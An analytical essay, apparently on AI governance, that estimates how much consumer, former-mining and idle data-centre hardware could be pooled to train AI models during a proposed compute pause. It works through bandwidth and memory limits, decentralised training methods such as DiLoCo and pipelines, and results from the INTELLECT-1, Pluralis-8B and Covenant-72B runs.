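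The real requirement could be far larger. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander defends a proposed US-Chinese deal called Plan A and discusses its estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices. The number is higher partly because most phones and laptops are far slower than a gaming card, and Alexander adds that delays and small memories waste much of their speed. He also points out that even the largest successful decentralised run so far used proper AI chips.

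He also does not expect growth in the stock of consumer hardware to change the situation quickly. At current growth rates, its total compute would not double until the mid-2030s, although an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner.

Under Buterin's pause, organizers could openly recruit volunteers to join a network of home computers. Alexander concludes that there is little to fear, because not even the Chinese government could enlist so many machines in secret, but that argument addresses cheating on a treaty.

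## How much consumer, mining and idle hardware exists and can be gathered

The computing power that organisers could gather by recruiting openly depends first on how many machines exist. Nobody keeps a census, so we have to estimate the total by multiplying a rough count of machines by a typical speed. Suppose people own 100 million gaming cards, each capable of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Their combined nominal speed would be 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the same as 5 million H100s. Sales figures and surveys of gamers' PCs provide better inputs than these round numbers, but the total is still uncertain by a factor of about ten.

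### Gaming cards

Shipment figures from Jon Peddie's market-research firm add up to about 47 million desktop graphics cards in the year to June 2026. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) put the third quarter of 2025 at 12.0 million, and I-Connect007 reported the firm's figure of 11.5 million for the fourth. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie) put the second quarter of 2026 at 12.5 million, and the 10% rise implies about 11.4 million for the first. Shipments were lower in 2024, and TechPowerUp reported that the firm's figure fell to 8.1 million in the third quarter.

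People keep their cards for years, and at 8 to 12 million a quarter, five years of sales come to between 160 and 240 million cards. The firm's forecasts of the number in use are mostly lower. In late 2024 it expected 119 million by 2028, a year later 152 million by 2029, and most recently 193 million by 2030. Sales recovered in between, but a change that large also shows how rough these forecasts are.

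Gaming laptops add to the total. Peddie, in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, expected about 25% of PCs to have a separate graphics processor. Manufacturers shipped 65 million PC processors that quarter, which would imply about 16 million separate graphics processors. Desktop cards account for 12 million of those, so laptops add roughly a third to the desktop count. The number of gaming GPUs in use is therefore between 120 million (the lowest forecast, without laptops) and 320 million (the highest sales estimate, with laptops), and 200 million is a reasonable middle figure.

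A graphics card's memory limits which training jobs it can run. The best evidence on how much memory consumer cards have comes from Steam, an online game shop that surveys its users' PCs every month. In November 2025, 33% of surveyed PCs had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 19% had 12 and 8% had 16, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*. By July 2026, the share with 16 gigabytes had reached 25.9%, slightly ahead of the 25.3% with 8 gigabytes, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*.

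Gamers almost certainly did not triple their stock of 16-gigabyte cards in eight months. HotHardware suspects that the survey counts integrated graphics, which borrow the PC's main memory, or records main memory as graphics memory. The most popular listed card sold with 16 gigabytes, the RTX 5060 Ti, had only 2.4% of users, and Nvidia also sells an 8-gigabyte version. TweakTown attributes part of the rise to a correction in how the survey counts AMD's newer Radeon cards. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* reports that the 64-gigabyte share rose by half a percentage point in July. No gaming card has that much memory, which lends some support to HotHardware's explanation.

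The survey's figures for single models also fluctuate. Khan's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* reported that the RTX 5070 went from 2.87% to 9.42% of users in February 2026. Across 200 million GPUs, that would mean 13 million new owners in a month, more than quarterly worldwide shipments of all models. The survey can therefore show that most gaming cards have 12 gigabytes or less, but it isn't accurate enough to count the larger ones. If 8 to 26% have 16 gigabytes, there are 16 to 52 million of them, and the lower half of that range is more plausible.

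Speed is harder to estimate than memory. The most common model in July 2026 was Nvidia's RTX 3060, with 3.7% of users. Nvidia's specifications imply that it performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half that when it keeps running totals at higher precision, as training usually requires. MIRI's ratio of 3 to 10 consumer machines per H100 implies at least 10^14 FLOP/s per card, which fits recent high-end cards better than consumer cards as a whole. A range of 2.5 × 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s per card covers most of this uncertainty.

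With 200 million GPUs at 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, the nominal total is 10 million H100-equivalents, twice the figure in the opening illustration. The total ranges from 3 million with the low inputs to 32 million with the high ones.

### Old mining cards and desktop AI machines

The size of the former Ethereum fleet is much less certain. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a start-up that builds software for decentralised training, says that Ethereum used about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at its peak, spread across several million GPUs. These figures are inconsistent. Seventy terawatt-hours a year is an average of 8 gigawatts. Across 5 million GPUs, that would be 1,600 watts each, several times what a gaming card draws. At 250 watts per card, including a share of the rest of the rig, 8 gigawatts would run about 32 million cards. Either the electricity figure is too high or the number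 of cards is too low, so the fleet could have been anywhere from 5 to about 30 million cards.

Sales figures don't clearly show how many graphics cards went to miners. Shipments reached 12.7 million in the third quarter of 2021, during the mining boom, according to TechPowerUp, and were more than a third lower three years later. By 2025 they were back at about 12 million without any Ethereum mining, so the earlier drop may not have been due to the loss of miners.

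At the same range of speeds as before, 5 to 30 million cards would have been worth 0.1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The low end assumes the slower speed, and the high end assumes 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Miners bought these cards before September 2022, so even the newest are now four years old, and some have surely failed. Miners also sold cards second-hand to gamers, and the gaming total already includes those. Former mining cards therefore give little reason to raise the overall estimate.

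Desktop AI machines, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark and the larger versions of Apple's Mac Studio, have far more memory than gaming cards. Neither company publishes their unit sales. A million such machines at 10^14 FLOP/s each would add 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the middle estimate for gaming GPUs. These machines may matter more for running open-weight models at home than for adding compute to a training pool.

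### Idle chips in data centres

In its December 2025 article on decentralised training, Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide and suggested that a significant fraction could sit idle for long periods. The largest single site held less than 2% of the total, so if even 2% of the chips were idle, they would have more combined capacity than that site.

Later evidence makes long idle periods look less common. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But most of the rest was in use for tasks such as recommending videos, serving smaller AI companies and running open-weight models. Hourly GPU rental prices also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be unlikely if large numbers of chips were sitting unused.

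Some chips sit unused for a while before they are installed. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Most of the remaining 4 to 8 million were on their way to data centres, where an industrial register would list them.

Old data-centre chips are a smaller pool. Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, in 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Together they have the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, and many are probably still in service. Nvidia had also sold around 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, according to the same estimates. As those chips age, large owners will replace some of them and sell them to smaller owners. If 1% ended up in clusters below a register's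 threshold, that would be 36,000 chips, each with the computing power of about 20 ordinary gaming cards and far better at training than 20 such cards.

Ownership figures give a loose upper limit on the size of this pool of small clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else had about 6 million H100-equivalents, but much of that is also in large data centres. xAI alone had about 550,000 at two sites in Memphis. There are no public figures on how much of the rest is in groups of 16 or fewer.

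A pause would create by far the largest stock of idle hardware by switching off the registered data centres. Keeping those chips off would require inspection and tamper-resistance, and rules for gaming PCs would not help.

### The total against the industrial stock

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the combined computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that yearly growth rate, the stock would have risen from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 40 million by the autumn of 2026.

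| Pool | Number of machines | Nominal H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs | 120–320 million | 3–32 million; middle estimate 10 million | Peddie's shipments and forecasts to mid-2026; assumed speeds |
| Former Ethereum cards | 5–30 million in 2022 | 0.1–1.5 million, partly included above | Gensyn's electricity and GPU figures |
| Desktop AI machines | No public count | About 0.1 million per million machines | Assumed speed |
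| A100 data-centre chips | 0.9 million | 0.28 million | Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2022–23 |
| AI chips awaiting installation | – | 4–8 million | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
| All dedicated AI chips | – | 20 million at the end of 2025; about 40 million by autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, with recent growth added |

The first and last rows do not overlap, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips. It includes chips not yet installed and does not subtract retired ones. It also compares chips by their 8-bit speed, whereas the estimate for gaming GPUs uses 16-bit speed. Epoch AI says the choice of 8-bit or 16-bit makes little difference for most AI chips, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

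Gaming GPUs make up about 20% of the world's combined nominal compute on the middle estimate, with a range of 7% to 44%. At 20%, even stopping every industrial chip would miss Buterin's target of a 90 to 99% cut, though at 7% it would just allow a 90% cut. The consumer share is shrinking, and if industrial compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year while the consumer stock stays about the same, gaming GPUs will fall below 10% in the second half of 2027 and below 1% around 2030.

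Buterin wrote of cutting "available" compute, and a gaming PC is not available to an AI project unless its owner agrees to lend it. A PC lent for eight hours a night does only a third of the work it could do running all day. The share of compute that AI projects could gather from such machines is therefore much smaller than the share these machines make up.

But a training run needs only a tiny fraction of the existing hardware. At 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, and with no losses from slow links or small memories, 640 cards could reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and 380,000 could match the largest runs of 2025. The larger number is about 0.2% of the gaming GPUs in use. The stock is large enough for such runs, so a pause would have to rely on few owners taking part or on the machines performing poorly once connected.

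### What volunteers have given

The largest volunteer computing project was the protein-simulation network Folding@home. Epoch AI gives its peak speed as 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about twice the March 2020 figure that Long uses. The peak exceeded the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time, but it equals the nominal speed of only about 2,400 H100s.

A training network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3. That is twenty times the treaty's cap but about a thirtieth of the largest training runs of 2025. The estimate is generous because it assumes the network does useful training at its peak speed day and night.

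In another respect, the comparison understates what a popular project could gather today, which is better estimated by combining the number of volunteers in 2020 with the hardware of 2026. Gensyn puts the number of Folding@home devices at 2 million, which works out at 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, about a fortieth of the speed assumed here for a gaming card. Many of the machines were ordinary PCs, and protein simulation uses more precise and therefore slower arithmetic than AI training. If 2 million people each lent a current gaming card, the nominal total would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, some forty times Folding@home's peak. If only one in ten had such a card, the total would still be 10,000.

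Fewer people would probably volunteer for AI training during a pause than volunteered for Folding@home at its peak. Folding@home reached that peak because people stuck at home in a pandemic wanted to help scientists, and no government was asking them to stop. A pause would presumably begin with governments announcing that further AI training was dangerous. Some people would join a network because of that announcement, but they would be defying an emergency measure rather than helping to fight a virus.

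Donors also have to pay for their own electricity, which Gensyn thinks limits volunteer projects compared with ones that make money. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life from 1999 to 2020, attracted over 5 million participants, according to Gensyn, but its machines never had to communicate with one another. Each received a batch of data, worked on it in the background and sent back a result, so a volunteer could switch off for a week without holding up anyone else.

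Volunteers have trained AI before, on a much smaller scale. Between 2017 and 2021, their machines played more than 10 million games of Go to help train Leela Zero, which became one of the strongest Go programs available. Each machine could play against itself without contacting the others, so this precedent is much closer to reinforcement learning than to pretraining a large language model.

### What payment has gathered

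Ethereum mining is the best evidence that money can bring in consumer hardware on a large scale. Miners used at least several million graphics cards of the kind that gamers own. A low estimate of 5 million slow cards gives a nominal total of about 125,000 H100-equivalents, fifty times Folding@home's peak.

Mining was unusually easy to pay for, however. The network rewarded miners with new coins, which they could sell on an exchange at any time. Anyone could check a miner's answer almost instantly, so cheating gained nothing, and the work needed only a slow internet connection. A training network has to verify that strangers really did the calculations they claim to have done. Gensyn describes this as especially difficult because different devices can produce slightly different results from the same work. The network also needs someone to value the finished model enough to support the coin's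 price.

Epoch AI uses Bitcoin instead, and measures the network in dollars because mining machines are useless for AI. The mining company IREN told investors in November 2024 that adding one exahash per second (10^18 guesses per second) cost about $30 million. The Bitcoin network was running at about 943 exahashes per second, which would cost about $28 billion at that rate. IREN assumed that nearly two-thirds of the cost was for mining machines and the rest for buildings and power, so an AI project could reuse only about $10 billion of the total.

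The $30 billion of Bitcoin equipment is best read as a measure of how much investment a decentralised reward can attract. Epoch AI calculates that this sum would pay for a gigawatt-scale data centre, able to train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s by mid-2026 and had cost about $35 billion, so one company's site was worth more than all of Bitcoin's equipment.

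Gensyn, like Long, instead measures Bitcoin by its electricity use. This is a bad guide to how much AI hardware the same investors could buy, because mining machines are cheap for the power they draw. Bitcoin uses about fifteen times as much electricity as that largest data centre would at full power, yet its equipment is worth less.

During a pause, a buyer with $30 billion could not legally build a large data centre and would have to buy other hardware, such as consumer graphics cards. The 12 million graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025 sold for $8.8 billion, or about $730 each. At that price, $30 billion would buy 41 million cards, close to a full year of the world's supply, but leave no money for the computers to put them in or the electricity to run them. Buying that many would raise prices and be obvious to every card manufacturer. A government that noticed could limit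 bulk sales without knowing where any individual card was.

### Epoch AI's forecast

The largest active training network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Templar, run by Covenant AI. Its effective throughput was 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 that of a leading data centre. At that speed it would reach the treaty's cap in 13 days. Templar shows that people can already gather enough outside compute to break a strict cap. It is much weaker evidence of what gaming PCs could do, since the largest successful decentralised run, as Scott Alexander noted, used proper AI chips.

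The largest decentralised training projects grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, a rate Epoch AI puts at about 20-fold a year. The largest centralised runs grew about fivefold a year but were still a thousand times larger. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long. It infers from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest networks could grow by another 30 to 3,000 times. With longer runs as well, they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as before. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training will not reach the frontier this decade, though it could produce larger open-weight models that remain some way behind the frontier.

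The lower limit of 30 depends on which network is the starting point. It fits one such as the start-up Prime Intellect's, which Epoch AI mentions. But judged by speed alone, Folding@home, the largest volunteer project in history, peaked at only 2.7 times Templar's capacity. Further growth would require paying contributors or attracting volunteers with much better hardware than those in 2020 had.

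Epoch AI also says that this room for growth would allow the current rate to continue for three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, runs would become 50 times larger in about 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years. A period of three to six years fits growth of about fourfold a year, the rate at which decentralised training is gaining on the frontier.

The error, if it is one, strengthens the conclusion. Decentralised runs would reach the upper limit that available hardware allows, about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, by late 2028, before they caught up with centralised training. The largest centralised runs, growing fivefold a year, would by then use around 6 × 10^28 FLOP, twenty times as much.

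### The forecast under a pause

A pause would stop the frontier from moving, so a pool would have to close only the existing gap. If decentralised training grew 20-fold a year, a thousandfold gap would shrink to fiftyfold after one year and to 2.5-fold after two. Decentralised training would therefore be close to the frontier by the end of a two-year pause. That much growth is within Epoch AI's estimate of what these networks could achieve, but only towards the upper end, where an AI network attracts money as successfully as Bitcoin did.

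The growth rate might fall as soon as a pause began. Start-ups achieved it from a very small base, with venture capital and AI chips that anyone could rent. A pause would stop cloud companies from renting out large clusters of those chips. The start-ups would then have to replace their best machines with gaming cards just to regain their earlier capacity.

But far more people would want outside compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At the same price, a gaming card with a twentieth of an H100's speed would earn up to $2,500 a year if none of that speed were wasted. If nine-tenths were wasted, it would earn $250, about the cost of running a 200-watt card continuously at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.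 Few gamers would rent out their cards for that. But if a pause removed most of the supply and the price rose fivefold, the same card would earn $1,250 a year with the same waste, more than it cost to buy.

Consumers already buy 47 million cards a year, some of them to replace older ones. At 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, those cards add up to about 2.4 million nominal H100-equivalents. Manufacturers could make more, because chip factories that had lost their data-centre customers would have spare capacity.

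All of this assumes that paying for the work is legal. Buterin's switch would stop machines but would not make it illegal for an AI company to rent gamers' PCs. The richest companies would be the easiest to stop, because a government could ban such payments and inspect a few dozen firms' accounts. A network that paid contributors in its own coin would be harder to stop, but the coin would be much less appealing if exchanges could not list it. Ethereum's miners bought millions of cards because they could exchange their earnings for ordinary money the same day.

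## How much training the pooled hardware could do after bandwidth and memory limits

A million gaming cards have a combined nominal speed of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, equal to that of 50,000 H100s. Scattered across a million homes, they would do less than a tenth of the useful training those H100s would do in a data centre. Home connections are slow, and no gaming card has enough memory for a large model. Engineers have found ways around both problems, but their main remedy for slow connections is to train separate copies of the model. The more copies there are, the less the model improves for each operation.

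### Slow connections

After each batch of data, machines training the same model must exchange a correction for every parameter (the gradient). If each machine holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, the exchange takes roughly:

exchange time = 2 × number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the data has to travel out and back. Epoch AI puts the typical upload speed of a home connection at 60 megabits per second. At that speed and 32 bits per parameter, a ten-minute exchange can handle a model of only about 600 million parameters. Even ten minutes per exchange is impractical, because a full training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of exchanges. For DeepSeek's v3 model, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take eight days, and the 235,000 or so exchanges in its training would take 5,000 years.

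The most important remedy is to exchange less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method that works in rounds:

1. Every replica starts the round with the same parameters.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own data for a set number of local steps.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The differences record how far it has moved and in which direction.
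4. The replicas average their differences and use the result to update the shared parameters, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds.
5. Every replica copies the updated parameters and begins the next round.

With eight replicas, this did as well as ordinary training while the machines communicated 500 times less.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) simulates the bandwidth needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. To keep the chips computing half the time, ordinary training needs 105 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 300 local steps between exchanges needs 0.5. That is still about eight times the speed of a typical home upload. But the simulated replicas finish a step in 0.8 seconds, and slower hardware would need less bandwidth because it would have more time between exchanges.

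Machines can also send less data in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Covenant AI did this when it trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Its software divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction.

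Discarding more than 98% of the numbers would normally ruin the training. The software prevents this with error feedback, in which each replica stores what it did not send and adds 95% of it to the next round's differences. A small correction that repeats in the same direction therefore builds up until it is large enough to send. With 146-fold compression, a ten-minute exchange over a home connection can cover about 80 billion parameters instead of 600 million.

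Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They give the connection limits as 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At that upload speed, sending one replica's update, which is about 16 gigabits after compression, would take 143 seconds, longer than the 70 seconds reported for all communication. The figures are consistent if the limits apply to each of a participant's eight chips. With a single connection at those speeds, communication would take around 11 minutes a round, and the chips would be computing only about 65% of the time.

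Downloads would take most of those 11 minutes, because each replica fetches every other replica's update. That was manageable with at most 20 replicas. With 10,000, each would have to download about 20 terabytes a round, so a large pool would need some machines to combine the updates first.

A third remedy is to compute and communicate at the same time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes how to exchange one group of parameters at a time while training continues. This could help a run like Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, whose machines computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7 minutes, according to Epoch AI's figures.

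Overlapping exchanges with training helps less on slow connections. Performance suffers if an exchange overlaps with more than about five local steps, so an exchange that takes as long as fifty steps still leaves nine-tenths of the wait. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found negligible gains at the low bandwidths it was aimed at. Its two test runs with overlap also failed, after about 500 and 900 steps, when the model's errors began to grow. These tests left out the division into groups, which the paper concludes is crucial for stable training.

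### Small memories

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With AdamW, the usual optimiser, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. A card with 24 gigabytes can therefore train about 1.5 billion parameters, before allowing for intermediate results. A single replica of a 72-billion-parameter model needs 48 such cards. Most gaming cards have 12 gigabytes or less, so a replica would need at least 96 of them.

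DiLoCo does not ease the memory limit because, like other forms of data parallelism, it requires every replica to hold the full model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) calls this infeasible for people without large clusters. The alternative is to split the model into a pipeline, in which each machine runs a few layers and passes its results to the machine with the next few. After the last layer, the corrections travel back through the machines in reverse order.

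A simple pipeline stops whenever one of its machines drops out. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) therefore assigns several machines to each group of layers. The system sends each piece of work along a temporary, random route and redistributes the machines after a failure. The researchers used it to train a model with a billion shared parameters on low-end data-centre GPUs that could become unavailable at any time, over connections slower than 200 megabits per second.

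Pipelines send different data than DiLoCo does, and far more often. Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model with outside contributors in May and June 2026. In that model, a single sequence of 4,096 tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one) produces 671 megabits of data at every boundary between machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that this would take several seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection, and that a run involves more than a hundred million sequences.

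*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes Pluralis's solution. The method makes the results passed between layers vary only along a small set of directions, which every machine knows in advance. Each machine then sends about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next machine reconstructs the full result exactly. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that this let them train billion-parameter models on low-end GPUs over 80-megabit connections as successfully as in a data centre.

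Machines in a pipeline spend a smaller share of their time waiting when the model is wider, because doubling the width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the calculation within each stage. But a larger model also needs more machines in each pipeline, and in Pluralis's system every extra stage adds another round trip for each piece of work.

These pipelines lose speed because they move at the pace of their slowest stage and because each machine calculates some results twice to save memory. In Pluralis's run, contributors could join only the five middle stages, where the GPUs were busy 42 to 50% of the time and achieved about 20% of their nominal speed. GPUs in the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran entirely on its own cloud machines, achieved 36 to 39%.

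Connections faster than the required 200 megabits per second did not help contributors. Network delay mattered more. Machines with the longest delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, although the machines with long delays also tended to have slower graphics cards.

The system is also poorly suited to people who lend a PC overnight. A PC that joins downloads a somewhat outdated copy of its layers, then follows the others for 400 steps and processes data for another 100 before its work counts. At about 50 seconds a step, this takes about seven hours, so a PC lent for eight hours a night would spend most of that time catching up.

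Slow cards with little memory can train very large models if their connections are good enough. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) calculates that 16 million GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory that were among the best available in 2012, could have performed 10^26 FLOP in three months. But this assumes data-centre connections of 8 gigabits per second between machines, with delays of a few millionths of a second. A home upload is over a hundred times slower, and its delays are thousands of times longer.

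### The cost of more replicas

Between exchanges, DiLoCo's replicas drift apart, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this cost by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas. At 2.4 billion parameters, the version with eight replicas had a 1.1% higher loss than one trained the ordinary way. (Loss measures a model's error in predicting text it has not seen.)

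A small difference in loss can take a lot of compute to make up. Epoch AI interprets these results to mean that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase reduces effective compute by the same factor, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as a central cluster to reach the same loss.

The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives a somewhat higher penalty:

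loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. To cancel the effect of more replicas, N has to grow in proportion to M^0.118. Charles and colleagues trained their models on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, or as M^0.236. The compute penalty is therefore 1.6-fold for eight replicas and about ninefold for 10,000.

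Both calculations are naive extrapolations from eight replicas to thousands. The true penalty could be lower, since it shrank as the models grew. With eight replicas, the extra loss fell from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters. But it may not keep shrinking, because in the largest tests, which used four replicas, the extra loss rose from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion.

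It could also be much higher because the best batch size may be too small to keep thousands of replicas busy. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows roughly with the cube root of the number of replicas, so a thousand times as many replicas should share a batch only about ten times as large. But a pipeline of 48 cards needs at least 48 sequences in progress to keep every card busy. With 10,000 such pipelines and sequences of 2,048 tokens, each step would use about a billion tokens. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens, as Covenant-72B did, would then take about 1,100 steps, compared with more than 110,000 in the actual run.

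The organisers of a very large pool would probably do better to train a larger model, with longer pipelines and fewer replicas. Nobody has shown that this works over home connections. Pluralis had about 16 replicas of most stages, and it chose not to add more to the slowest stage because the replicas might drift too far apart.

### What three internet training runs achieved

The best-documented internet runs used much better hardware than a typical gaming PC.

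| | INTELLECT-1 | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 8.6 billion | 72 billion |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Participants' hardware | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus Pluralis's own | Up to 20 contributors at a time, each expected to have at least eight B200s |
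| Gaming cards | None | 55% of outside machines over the whole run | None reported |
| Result | 32.7% on MMLU | Training loss of 2.41 | 67.1% on MMLU |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues tested both models themselves. INTELLECT-1 did worse than Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 41.7% but was trained on twice as much data. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research was training over the internet, did no better than guessing, scoring 24.2% at the stage they tested.

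Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that training over the internet can produce a good model. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that got 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much data, but it did worse on several other tests. We can't tell from this comparison how much decentralisation reduced the model's quality, because Covenant AI also had newer training data and methods. Its contributors used B200s, data-centre chips from the generation after the H100, so the result is little evidence of what gaming PCs could do.

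The run was also slower than Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of Templar, Covenant AI's network. Each contributor processed about 12 million tokens in a 20-minute round. With an average of 17 contributors, and the usual six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10^17. Either the network had far more hardware than this run used, or the estimate was too high. At the lower speed, reaching the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would take more than five months instead of 13 days, which would still fit within a one-year pause.

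Anyone could contribute to Covenant-72B without approval, so the network had to check the updates they submitted. It tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model, and ranked contributors by the results. On average, 24 contributors submitted updates in each round and the network used 17. Some of the rest failed the checks, and others were spares in case a contributor dropped out.

Pluralis-8B is the only one of the three runs that used gaming cards. To join, a machine needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Of the 330 contributing machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, Nvidia's most powerful gaming cards, and the rest had professional or data-centre cards. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, many times what a gaming PC has. Many of the gaming cards were therefore probably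 in servers or workstations.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Its machines in the first and last stages made up 30% of the total nominal speed. If its machines in the middle stages were equally fast, its share was about 56%. Gaming cards made up at most about half of the outside machines and were slower than most of the others, so they probably provided less than a quarter of the total.

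The whole run averaged about 9 × 10^15 useful FLOP/s. At that speed, reaching the treaty's cap would take more than three and a half years. Avraham and colleagues put the run's efficiency, in tokens processed per unit of nominal computing power, at 63% of a central H100 cluster's. That ratio excludes any loss in model quality. The model's training loss was only slightly higher than that of a centrally trained version, but both used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't capture any harm from the compression itself.

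Pluralis admitted only about 60 contributors at a time, so only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that requested a place during the run got one. The shared directory that the machines used to find one another became nine to ten times slower after outside machines joined. In a separate test with a smaller model, training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging. A pool of a million PCs would have thousands of times as many participants as this run, with slower connections and less reliable owners.

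### A million gaming cards

A pool's effective throughput is roughly:

number of cards × speed of each × share online × utilisation ÷ replica penalty

Suppose owners lend a million gaming cards, which is half the number of machines Folding@home had and about 0.5% of all gaming GPUs. Each card has a nominal speed of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and half are online at any time. They run at 30% of their nominal speed, the figure Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre. This is generous for home PCs, since Pluralis's middle stages reached about 20%. At 48 cards per replica, the half-million online cards form about 10,000 replicas. The two extrapolations give sixfold and ninefold penalties for that many replicas, and this example uses sevenfold.

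The result is about 10^18 FLOP/s. In 100 days the pool would do training equivalent to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a central cluster, and in two years 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards lent | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Nominal speed of each (FLOP/s) | 2.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Share online | One third | Half | 80% |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Replica penalty | 4-fold | 7-fold | 10-fold |
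| Effective throughput (FLOP/s) | 4 × 10^16 | 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| Training in 100 days (FLOP) | 4 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Training in two years (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 9 months | 11 days | 12 hours |

Even the low case passes the treaty's cap within a year, though it assumes a network could bring a returning PC up to date much faster than Pluralis's network does. The middle case passes the cap in days, but after two years it reaches only about a ninth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025.

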